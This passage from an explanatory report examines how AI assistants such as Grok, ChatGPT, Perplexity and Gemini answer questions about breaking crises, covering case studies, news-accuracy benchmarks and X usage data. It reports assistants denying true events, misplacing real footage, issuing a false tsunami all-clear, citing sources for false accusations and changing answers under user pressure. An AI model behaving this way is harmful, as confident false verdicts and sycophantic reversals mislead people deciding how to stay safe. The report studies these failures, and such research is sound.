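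Failing to search is most harmful when an event is surprising. An assistant that has missed a minor storm will probably give a vague answer, but one that has missed the capture of a president has a great deal of older material in which he is still in office. A neighbor who hadn't heard the news might say so and turn on the radio, but ChatGPT and Perplexity took the lack of any record of the capture in their data as evidence that it had not happened. Perplexity also warned the user against people who were telling the truth.

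People also use an assistant's denials to support rumors. After the Bondi shooting, conspiracy theorists claimed that a survivor with blood on his face was a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim. They cited an answer in which Grok called an authentic photograph of him "staged" or "fake". According to The Standard, some users also shared an AI-generated picture of somebody painting the blood on. A reader could easily have mistaken the false picture and Grok's false answer for independent evidence of the same story.

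Similarly, after Kirk's death, conspiracy theorists claimed that the video of the shooting was AI-generated and that the incident was staged. Hany Farid analyzed several of the videos and found no sign of manipulation, though he had also seen some AI-generated ones. Because fakes exist, people can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. If an assistant wrongly calls a real video fake, those people can cite its answer as support.

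### Putting real footage in the wrong place

On the first day of the 2026 war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 160 children and five staff. Videos of the scene spread online, and when users asked Grok where they came from, it said they showed the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It told some users that pictures of the victims' freshly dug graves were from Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave others a different explanation.

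A wrong location can have the same effect as a denial. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that several posts accused people of passing off footage of earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan as footage from Minab. Grok's answer about Peshawar supported this false rumor, and a user who believed the answer would have had less reason to believe reports of the strike. It was already possible to establish the true location. Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, began checking the videos within hours and traced key footage to the school.

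Grok described the verified clip of Ahmed disarming the gunman at Bondi as an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree, perhaps to trim it. It said that other footage from the attack showed Cyclone Alfred, which had hit the Australian coast earlier that year. Grok did not acknowledge that this footage came from Bondi until another user pressed it to reconsider.

That correction is less reassuring than it seems. The user who pressed Grok presumably had reason to think it was wrong, but people who ask because they don't know can seldom dispute the answer. An assistant that changes its answer under pressure may also do so for a user who is mistaken. The correction was useful mainly because later readers of the thread could see it.

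Alex Mahadevan, who directs the digital literacy project MediaWise at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the words of the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would. This could explain why Grok gave two accounts of the video of missiles falling like rain. In English it dated the scene and described it as Iranian strikes on Israel, while in Arabic it said the video was unrelated to Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, and speakers of the two languages came away with different false beliefs about the video.

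Mahadevan advises people to ask an assistant to describe only what it can see, read any visible text, and list what is too blurry to identify. He advises against asking "Is this real?" because the question pushes the model to guess at things the image doesn't show, but whether the image is real is what a frightened person most wants to know. Narrow questions don't guarantee accurate answers either. Reading text is one of the tasks he recommends, and the assistant got the missile's inscription wrong.

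### A false all-clear

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's coast, and authorities around the Pacific issued tsunami warnings. Hawaii's warning began at 2:43 p.m. local time. That evening, Grok told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves", and added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), the waves did not reach the islands until later in the evening.

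The official record shows how wrong Grok was. At 8:20 p.m., Governor Josh Green said that an all-clear was still two to three hours away. The warning center downgraded the warning to an advisory at 10:38 p.m., according to the running updates in Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025). The state did not announce that the threat was over until the next day, in the Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025).

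An assistant should find this kind of question easier than the others, because whether a warning was in force depended on what one agency had announced, while nobody could yet say for certain how high the waves would be in Hawaii. Four minutes after its false answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. So Grok had access to the correct information, and which answer people got was a matter of luck.

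The false answer also named the right agency, a precise time and a reason, all of which ought to make an answer trustworthy. To dampen a rumor, an answer needs checkable information from a trusted source, but information that looks checkable helps only if somebody checks it. People deciding whether to leave their homes may not have time to check.

A mistaken all-clear is also worse than a mistaken alarm of the same size, because someone who goes back to the coast too early may drown, while someone who leaves unnecessarily only loses an evening. This time the danger passed without major damage. Merely linking to the warning center and telling people to follow its latest notice would have been safer, even if the notice was sometimes a few minutes out of date.

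Grok replied to one person who complained, "We'll improve accuracy." Users also reported that Google's AI Overviews gave wrong information about tsunami warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic had added "+ai" to a search to make the summary appear, so people who searched normally may not have seen that answer. Google replied that Search updates quickly as new information appears on the web, and that it now showed a dedicated alert to people searching about the tsunami. Putting an official alert at the top of the page avoids the risk that a model will garble it.

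### When the answers helped

Grok also corrected rumors during the 2026 war, often by relying on the same fact-checkers who were recording its mistakes. ASL19 counted Grok's replies on X that mentioned Factnameh and found three on February 27, the day before the war, 147 on February 28 and 214 on March 1. By the ceasefire on April 8, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. Some of these replies used Factnameh's findings to confirm that the Minab footage was real, while other Grok replies supported the rumor that it came from elsewhere.

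The 560 mentions don't measure Grok's accuracy, because ASL19 selected replies that cited its own service. That selection favors cases in which Grok had found good evidence and leaves out replies about the same claims that lacked such evidence. The number is also small compared with the nearly 130,000 conflict-related posts that Grok published in four days of the earlier war. Still, nearly two thirds of the mentions came in the first two days of the war, when people most needed reliable information, and many reached readers who would never have visited a Persian fact-checking site.

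An assistant can make such corrections only if it can find the fact-check. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organizations said they blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did. Organizations may have good reasons to block them, such as keeping control of their work, but their corrections may then be missing from assistants' answers.

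Full Fact tested the effect of publishing a correction more directly by asking its questions again after its articles had appeared. Among the claims for which it reports the later answers, four concerned emergencies or war:

| Claim | Mistaken before the article | After the article |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated picture showed a damaged window on a Ryanair flight | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three gave correct answers |
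| An AI-generated picture showed Jewish charity ambulances burning in a real arson attack in London | Grok | Grok gave a correct answer and cited Full Fact |
| A fake picture showed a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok was still wrong |
| A real video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates circulated with a false caption | Gemini 3.1 Pro, which called the video AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro was still wrong |

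These results support DFRLab's observation that Grok's answers about the airport video improved once it could cite a Community Note. They also show that an assistant may not use a published correction. Fixing one mistake can even introduce another. When Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, it began to claim that he was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected to the trial. Full Fact accessed the models through a developer interface, which OpenAI said differs from what ordinary ChatGPT users see. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that, when it checked, its website consistently debunked the same claims. These are fair criticisms of any attempt to rank the products. But Google ran its check only after Full Fact contacted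 it, so the check cannot show what the website would have told people before the corrections appeared.

Other reports describe good answers from assistants. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign governments, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In September 2026, outside any crisis, Grok repeatedly defended an altered photograph of a White House dinner as authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said it had too little evidence to decide, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Someone who asked only one assistant would not have known the others disagreed.

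An assistant can be useful even when no correction exists yet. The post claiming that General Qaani was safe in Israel had more than four million views, and Grok consistently declined to confirm it. Grok could also have told users that the same author had earlier published the same post as an April Fool's joke. That would have given them a strong reason to doubt it, and Grok would not have had to claim to know where Qaani was.

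The fake airport video shows that even a correct public answer can have little effect. The man who uploaded it insisted it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it answered that the video was "likely fabricated". Users went on asking Grok about it hundreds of times, and the video reached more than 6.8 million views. Some of those users may have missed the first answer among the other replies, and some may have hoped for a different one.

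## Tests of accuracy on fresh news

Researchers who choose their questions in advance can calculate an error rate, which case reports cannot provide. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues did this for same-day news by asking each of six assistants 2,100 questions over 14 days.

Each day the researchers collected the top fifteen stories from each of six BBC services: Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, English for the United States and Canada, and French for Africa. One of Google's Gemini models then wrote 25 questions for each service. Each question asked for one detail from a story, such as a figure, a place or an official's exact words, and offered five possible answers. The assistants could search the web, as they can for ordinary users.

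Four of the six assistants answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash led with 95.6 percent, or about one mistake in every 22 questions, while GPT-5 made about one in every seven. In 2022, the best systems scored roughly 60 percent on a test built from weekly news quizzes. The tests differ, but assistants have clearly become much better at finding a fact that a news organization has published.

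### Answers without options

People who ask about the news don't usually supply five possible answers. For one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the assistants the same questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 87 percent with the options and about 70 percent without them. The strongest assistants lost 11 to 13 points and the weakest lost 22. The options evidently helped, perhaps because an assistant could rule some of them out or use their wording in its search.

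Even in the harder version, the questions helped the assistants in ways a frightened person can't, by including the date and describing a real event precisely. Someone who has heard a bang and seen three posts about it may not know whether there was an explosion.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test four AI assistants and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions chosen from ones that audiences had asked. Journalists judged each answer as a whole and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the 2,709 answers.

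The 45 percent includes answers whose significant problems were not factual errors. The most common significant problem was sourcing (31 percent), such as a citation that did not support the claim. Only 20 percent of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. The broadcasters also want more control over how assistants use their journalism, so their staff were not neutral judges. Even so, the share of answers in which BBC journalists found significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent in this one.

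One of the questions was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Of the answers, 47 percent had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent for the question of how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck about two months before the test, so the web contained a long series of outdated death tolls that an assistant could mistake for the latest one.

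### Local details and the Hindi gap

In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy was 79 percent for questions in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. All six assistants did worst in Hindi, although they wrote it fluently. They often failed to find the Hindi report and used an English source on the same subject instead. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the assistants relied on English-language maritime sources, which gave 10 to 12 percent.

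Such an answer is hard to catch because it comes from a real source and sounds reasonable. When assistants answered questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are difficult in every language, and the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have biased the searches towards English.

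Local stories are difficult because assistants have trouble finding them. In 39 percent of errors, the assistant found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33 percent it found a related source with different details. The first kind of error was concentrated in stories about villages, local administration and people whom few outlets quote. People near a flood or a shooting need this kind of local information, such as which road is closed or which school the police have searched. The headline score of over 90 percent therefore probably overstates how reliable the assistants are for people in danger.

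The test also gives a little evidence on whether assistants drop hedges. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 23 of 1,497 errors to a lost or misused qualifier, such as treating a proposed measure as already enacted. But most of the answers were names, numbers or places, so an assistant could have dropped every "reportedly" in the story and still picked the right option.

### When the question contains a mistake

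For four days the researchers also altered a set of English questions so that each contained one false detail. They added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer". To score, an assistant had to reject the false premise or find the correct fact despite it.

One altered question concerned an avalanche near Lake Tahoe in California. It correctly stated that all nine missing people had been found dead, then asked what the sheriff had said about the makeup of the group of six survivors. The BBC report had described the nine victims as six friends, including a pair of sisters, and three mountain guides. One option repeated that description word for word.

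An assistant that searched for the avalanche and the sheriff would probably find the right report, recognize the wording and choose that option, which would describe the dead as survivors. The correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer". Counting the people would have revealed the trap, because six friends and three guides make nine and the question asked about six.

This test is closer than the others to a question about a rumor. Many crisis rumors attach a false detail to a real event, and people who have heard one tend to assume it is true in their questions. A relative who had heard that the group of friends was safe might have asked nearly the same question about the avalanche. The assistant has to notice that something in the question is wrong, in addition to looking up a detail as it would for an ordinary news question.

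Four assistants took this test, with 100 questions each. The same four had answered between 88 and 96 percent of the unaltered questions correctly.

| Assistant | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than random guessing among the six options. Grok 4 gave the most correct answers but often found the right fact without pointing out the mistake in the question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually spotted the mistake but often still chose a wrong option.

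The first column probably matters more to someone asking about a rumor. A person who learns that the "six survivors" are a mistake has reason to doubt the rumor, even if the assistant then gets something else wrong. The figures may be a little high, though, because the researchers counted a premise as noticed if the model flagged it in its reasoning, and a user may read only the final answer.

Assistants do not always accept what a question assumes. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. Huo reports that when researchers asked six chatbots "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", all six challenged the premise. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots countered conspiracy theories slightly more often when the question took the theory for granted (78 percent of the time) than when it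 was neutral (73 percent).

The results probably differ because the monastery claim was a conspicuous falsehood about who had carried out a major attack, and reporters had already refuted it, while everything in the avalanche question was true except one detail. Early rumors are often more like the avalanche question. For example, the attack is real, but the reported number of gunmen is wrong and no one has refuted it yet. Still, an AI model wrote these questions to mislead, so 19 to 70 percent is not an estimate of how often assistants correctly answer real questions about rumors.

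### Asking about false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports the results for June 2025, the month of the war between Israel and Iran. Eleven chatbots gave 330 responses, of which 28 percent repeated the false claim, 60 percent refuted it and 12 percent gave no answer. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that the share repeating the false claim fell to 20 percent in July.

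Talbot and Olson attribute the June result to breaking news, because false claims spread before reporters could check them. This explanation fits the law of rumor. But NewsGuard also changed the claims from month to month, and July's claims may have been easier.

The claim that chatbots repeated most in June was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. It came from a screenshot of a flight-tracking site. Six days after it appeared, six of the eleven chatbots stated it as fact. By then the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had carried the story, so an assistant that preferred established outlets would have found support for it. NewsGuard refuted the claim by looking up the individual flights and writing to the tracking site, whose spokesman confirmed that no plane from the airline in question had entered Iranian airspace. An assistant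 could in principle have looked up the flights, but it would have had to check the story even though two established outlets had carried it.

Later results show no steady improvement. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated 35 percent of false claims in August 2025 and more than 28 percent in January 2026, although the January test included newer models such as ChatGPT-5.2.

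In July 2026 NewsGuard and NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, using one neutral and one leading question about each. Huo reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time on average. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

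Meta AI failed this standard when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It credited the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and somebody reading on a phone during an emergency might never get that far.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. The chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often than the results themselves. Without an assistant, people would usually turn to a search engine or a social media feed, both of which also carry rumors. Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use.

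All the claims in these NewsGuard and NPR tests were false, so an assistant that denied everything would have earned a perfect score. It would also have wrongly denied that a tsunami hit Iloca in 2010. Tests that contain only false claims can show whether an assistant resists them, but not whether it can tell them apart from true ones.

### Recent conspiracy theories

In late 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, posing as a casually curious user. Five of the theories were old, and four concerned current news: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants in the United States were eating pets, that the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump was staged, and that Trump had rigged the 2024 election.

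Fact-checkers had had less time to publish on all four theories, but chatbots still countered the hurricane theory with facts and reliable sources about as consistently as they did long-debunked theories. They were much weaker on the claims of a staged shooting and a rigged election. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that general restrictions on election questions played a part. Another possible reason is that a chatbot can reject a man-made hurricane from what it already knows about weather, but needs reports of the event to say anything useful about a shooting.

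The worst answers came from Grok in "Fun Mode", which joked about the election theory and told the user, "There's evidence of smoke". It often pointed users to more material promoting a theory. The seven chatbots are now two years old and their makers have replaced them, so the differences between theories matter more in the long run than the ranking of products.

### How often assistants decline to answer

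Assistants now rarely refuse questions about the news. In the EBU's test they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's earlier round. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions that chatbots left unanswered fell from 31 percent to zero, while the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent.

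NewsGuard explains this as a trade-off. Chatbots had often declined to answer questions about events newer than their training data. Once they could search the web, they answered these questions, but sometimes relied on unreliable pages.

The figures support a milder conclusion. Every response repeats the claim, refutes it or gives no answer, so refutations must also have risen, from 51 to 65 percent. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, 17 went to false claims and 14 to refutations. Greater willingness to answer may not explain the whole increase in errors, because the share of false responses among answered questions also rose, from 26 to 35 percent. Perhaps the chatbots had previously declined the hardest questions, or perhaps the claims in August 2025 were harder, since the rate in July had been only 20 percent.

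Even so, the prediction that early answers will repeat rumors applied only to assistants that always answer, and by these counts most assistants now answer almost every time.

Whether a refusal helps depends on what the assistant tells the user. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave stock replies to 36 of the questions from FitzGerald and colleagues, one of which said that it was still learning to discuss elections and politics and suggested a Google search. Such a reply spreads no rumor, but it leaves the user as uncertain as before. An assistant could instead say, "Police have confirmed a shooting but have not said how many attackers there were," which leaves the question open but tells the user what is known so far. NewsGuard counts non-responses as failures along with false claims. That is fair when a refutation exists, as it did for the claims in its tests, but the same rule would also count an honest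 answer in the first hour of an attack as a failure.

### Pictures, newer models and the first hours

The tests described so far used written questions, but many crisis rumors arrive as pictures or videos. Full Fact asked assistants about these too, just before publishing its fact-checks. In the first five months of the 2026 trial, it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and six afterwards. Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or videos. For example, two Gemini models and Grok mistook footage of a gas explosion in Russia for a large fire in Belfast. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so its list gives no error rate, but the list suggests that scores from text-only tests overstate how accurately assistants answer questions about footage.

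Newer models may do better than most of these results imply. By April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues were using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the answers of the older models they tested, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released more models since. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also differed by 51 points on false premises, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent in the technology.

Full Fact's newer benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, gives some grounds for optimism. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and in a few cases gave different answers to the same question over time. The questions covered topics such as voter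 ID and asylum support, where the facts change over months rather than within the hour, as they can during a disaster.

None of these tests covers the period before anyone has published a reliable report. Suzgun and colleagues used published BBC stories, and NewsGuard and NPR scored answers against completed fact-checks. Full Fact asked its questions before its own articles came out, but its reporters had already done the checking. Most of the questions came from researchers or an AI model rather than the public, though other researchers have taken questions that X users asked Grok and compared its answers with fact-checkers' verdicts.

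To test accuracy in the first hours of an event, researchers would have to question assistants while it was still unfolding, perhaps after ten minutes, an hour and six hours, and save whatever the assistants could have found each time. They would then score each answer against the evidence available at that moment. They would also include rumors that later proved true. In the Lakemba case, for example, several news accounts were reporting police raids at noon, and one local user had said that officers were visiting a mosque. An assistant that reported both claims and said that the police had confirmed neither would deserve full marks. One that flatly denied the raids would have been right, but the evidence available at noon was not enough to support the denial.

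## Usage records: who asks, when, and how far the answers travel

The accuracy tests used questions that researchers chose or wrote. Posts that tag @grok on X show what people ask unprompted. These questions are public and timestamped, and X counts the views of each answer. Several research groups have collected large numbers of these exchanges. Their data leave out private chats and mix emergencies with ordinary days, so they are only a rough guide to what happens in a crisis.

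### What people ask Grok

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 questions and answers from the first twelve weeks in which people could tag Grok, March 7 to May 28, 2025. They used a language model to sort the questions by purpose. In about 37 percent, people asked for information, such as who was in a picture, and in 18 percent they asked Grok to verify a claim. They wanted an opinion or help in an argument in another 12.5 percent, and a joke in 10 percent. Politics was the most common subject, at 38 percent of exchanges, while 12 percent were about crime and 9.5 percent about war.

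Four in five questions were replies in an existing thread. People mostly ask Grok about something already circulating, much as people called the rumor centers about a story they had heard from a neighbor.

Some of the questions have no factual answer. *@GrokSet* (2026) describes users who treat Grok as a referee in political disputes, such as by asking which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose. Outside X, *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026) examined about 2,500 claims that 457 people wanted checked, and found that evidence could not settle about one in four. A verdict of "true" or "false" on such questions would mislead the people asking, even if the assistant had every relevant document.

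Other questions are not sincere. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 replies from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok "is this true" or something similar. A language model classed 24 percent of them as rhetorical or as not really asking anything. People can use "@grok is this true?" to mock whoever wrote the post, so many such questions under a post show less doubt than they seem to.

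### Who asks

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 77 percent of users asked only one question. This probably overstates how many people try Grok once and give up, because a sample of Grok's replies misses many of the same people's other questions. Just over half of the questions were in languages other than English, and 6 percent were in Hindi, the language in which assistants did worst on fresh news.

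Political loyalty seems to affect which assistant people choose. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) examined English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity's account on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to request fact-checks of posts by Republicans than of posts by Democrats.

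American Republicans tend to distrust professional fact-checkers and large news outlets, yet many of them ask Grok questions, and Grok often relies on those same sources. This complicates the prediction that distrustful people will not ask. But if each political side uses its own assistant, the two sides can get different answers. When both assistants had rated the same post, they agreed 53 percent of the time, and in 14 percent of cases one called the claim true and the other false.

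The reported size of this study varies. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841 requests, while Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* gives almost 1.4 million. Wack and Warren cite the latest version, from September 2026, which counts 1,555,275 and still finds the partisan split. The percentages for agreement between the two assistants come from the February version.

Demand has not faded since. Mantzarlis (*Who gets Grokked the most?*, 2026) put it at tens of thousands of users a day. Wack and Warren's data, a 10 percent sample, imply a total of about 8,000 requests a day in early 2026, counting only those that used one of a handful of English phrases.

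None of these studies tests the prediction that questions surge when the stakes are high and official news is scarce, because none compares similar events that differ in how much officials said.

### What the answers are worth

Renault and colleagues also asked professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts that Grok had checked. Wack and Warren report that in the latest version, Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time on 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The gap was wider in the February version, which used a sample of 100 posts. Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers was 54.5 percent, compared with 64.0 percent among the fact-checkers themselves.

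In the new figures, Grok agreed with individual fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, on posts that were evidently hard to rate as true, false or uncertain. This does not mean that Grok was wrong about 42 percent of the posts. A sample of 188 is too small to establish a difference of 1.4 percentage points in either direction. The fact-checkers could also use evidence that had appeared since, so the comparison does not measure how well Grok judges a report that is ten minutes old. Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but strongly advises against relying on it for fast-moving news and images of conflict.

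Wack and Warren found that Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts they studied and judged 51.4 percent of those true. For posts about war and geopolitics, the share was 50.8 percent. If those verdicts are roughly right, an assistant that denied everything people questioned would be wrong about half the time, as the prediction about blanket denial implies.

The true share may have been somewhat lower. Posts that Grok judged false attracted more questions, so counting questions instead of posts lowers the figure to 46.9 percent. Wack and Warren also had to leave out posts that had disappeared by August 2026, and people may delete false posts sooner than true ones. As a check, they ran a sample of the posts through one of Perplexity's models. Where that model could reach a conclusion, its verdicts matched 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. But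 two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes. Many of the questioned posts also concerned matters that had long been public, so half may be the wrong figure for unconfirmed reports in the first hour of an attack.

Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4 percent of its answers. In another 59.8 percent it referred vaguely to reports or searches, and in the rest it just asserted a verdict. An answer should dampen a rumor only if it adds something checkable from a trusted source, and about seven in ten of these answers gave the reader nothing to check. An answer that names a source can still be false. After Charlie Kirk's murder, Grok cited CNN and the New York Times for a false accusation.

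Grok declined to judge only about 2 percent of the posts it answered questions about, though it gave a mixed verdict on another 20 percent. In some of those mixed verdicts, Grok may have accurately said that the evidence was incomplete, which is often the best answer in a crisis.

### Fast answers that few people see

People usually take much longer to ask Grok to verify a post than Grok takes to reply. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, half of the verification requests came more than six hours after the post appeared, while requests for jokes came after a median of 16 minutes. Grok typically replied in under three minutes, and by early 2026 Wack and Warren found a median reply time of 59 seconds. A faster model would therefore hardly change when answers arrive.

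Crisis rumors can fade in much less than six hours. The false report of a hijacked WestJet plane rose and collapsed within an hour, and hardly anyone was still spreading the rumor about police raids in Lakemba when the police denied it after 81 minutes. At the median delay of six hours, Grok's first answer about either rumor would have come hours after it had faded. But that median covers posts of every sort, and the delay is measured from when a post is published, not from when the person asking first sees it. People probably ask sooner during an attack, when they are checking their feeds constantly.

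Few people besides the asker see the reply. Bobek and colleagues found that the median answer received 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Grok answered 312 times under the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. At 44 views each, those answers would have had about 13,700 views in total. Answers under such a popular post probably got more views than the median, but they would have needed about 50 times that total to reach a tenth of the video's views.

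An answer with 44 views works much like a private chat, because the person who asked may be the only one who learns from it. This weakens the contrast between public and private questions.

A displayed Community Note sits directly under the post, so everyone who sees the post afterwards can read it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that displayed notes reduce reposts and likes, and that earlier notes reduce them more. But among the posts that people had asked Grok about in spring 2025, the first note that raters found helpful came a median of 21 hours after the post. In 86 percent of the cases that eventually got such a note, somebody had asked Grok before it appeared.

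Wack and Warren found that the median displayed note arrived 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Of the 29,294 posts in their main sample, 15.6 percent had a note, but only 3.3 percent had one on display. Part of that gap is by design, since X does not display notes that confirm a post. But even among posts that Grok judged false, only 7 percent had a displayed note.

Community Notes also has thin coverage of some of the most contested subjects. In October 2026, NewsGuard examined false claims about the US midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of them (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026). Someone checking a frightening post on X will therefore usually find no note, and will get an answer from Grok only by asking or by scrolling down to someone else's question.

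### Are assistants displacing Community Notes?

If people ask Grok instead of writing or requesting notes, answers that a few dozen people see could replace corrections that thousands of X readers would have seen. Grok's own answers could also get worse, because it uses notes as evidence, as it did under the airport video.

The most direct evidence comes from a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator describes. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project note activity without it. In the following three months, requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suggest that chatbots may be a substitute for them, though they say they have no evidence that chatbots caused the drop.

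The three-month baseline is short and includes a presidential inauguration, so interest in political posts may have been about to fall anyway. The program also had problems that could have discouraged volunteers even without competition from Grok. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that a minority of contributors wrote most of the notes, that contributors kept leaving, and that a large and growing majority of notes never appeared.

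Bobek and colleagues see Grok and the notes program as complementary. After adjusting for popularity, they found that posts that drew more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note. But Grok could still have drawn volunteers away from the whole program. Notes would then have become rarer on all posts, and comparing posts from the same weeks would not reveal the decline.

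The yearly totals suggest that note-writing did decline and then rose again. Wack and Warren counted about 1.05 million notes written in 2024, an election year, 810,000 in 2025, and 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026, using X's public data.

Much of the recovery probably came from AI-written notes. X began accepting them in 2025, and Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight bots produced 50.3 percent of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, conclude that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them, but these researchers belong to the team at X that runs the program.

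AI writers have not made Community Notes much faster, because people still have to rate the notes. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. AI writers also depend on published information. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumors, built one to correct claims about the 2026 midterms. It often has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker has published the information it needs, because many government websites block automated visitors and officials are busiest when rumors about them are spreading (DiResta 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*).

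An accurate note can also fail to win over raters from both sides. When influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed the claim. Human and AI writers submitted notes, but none passed.

Even a note that X never approves can mislead people. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note was wrong and X never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a post he later deleted.

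Assistants may well have drawn some people away from Community Notes in 2025, but the larger change since then is that AI now writes many of the notes. DiResta reports that X runs the six dominant AI writers. If Grok cites a note that another AI system wrote from the same search results, a reader may take the two for independent sources. Human raters still check the notes, but they can make the same mistake if their searches turn up the same few early reports.

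### Putting an assistant into a model of rumor

The standard mathematical model of rumor gives a way to think about how much difference an assistant can make if few people see its answers. Daley and Kendall proposed the model in the 1960s, and Maki and Thompson later simplified it. *Moderate deviations for the Maki–Thompson rumour model* (2026) divides the population into "ignorants", who have not heard the rumor, "spreaders", who are passing it on, and "stiflers", who know it but have stopped.

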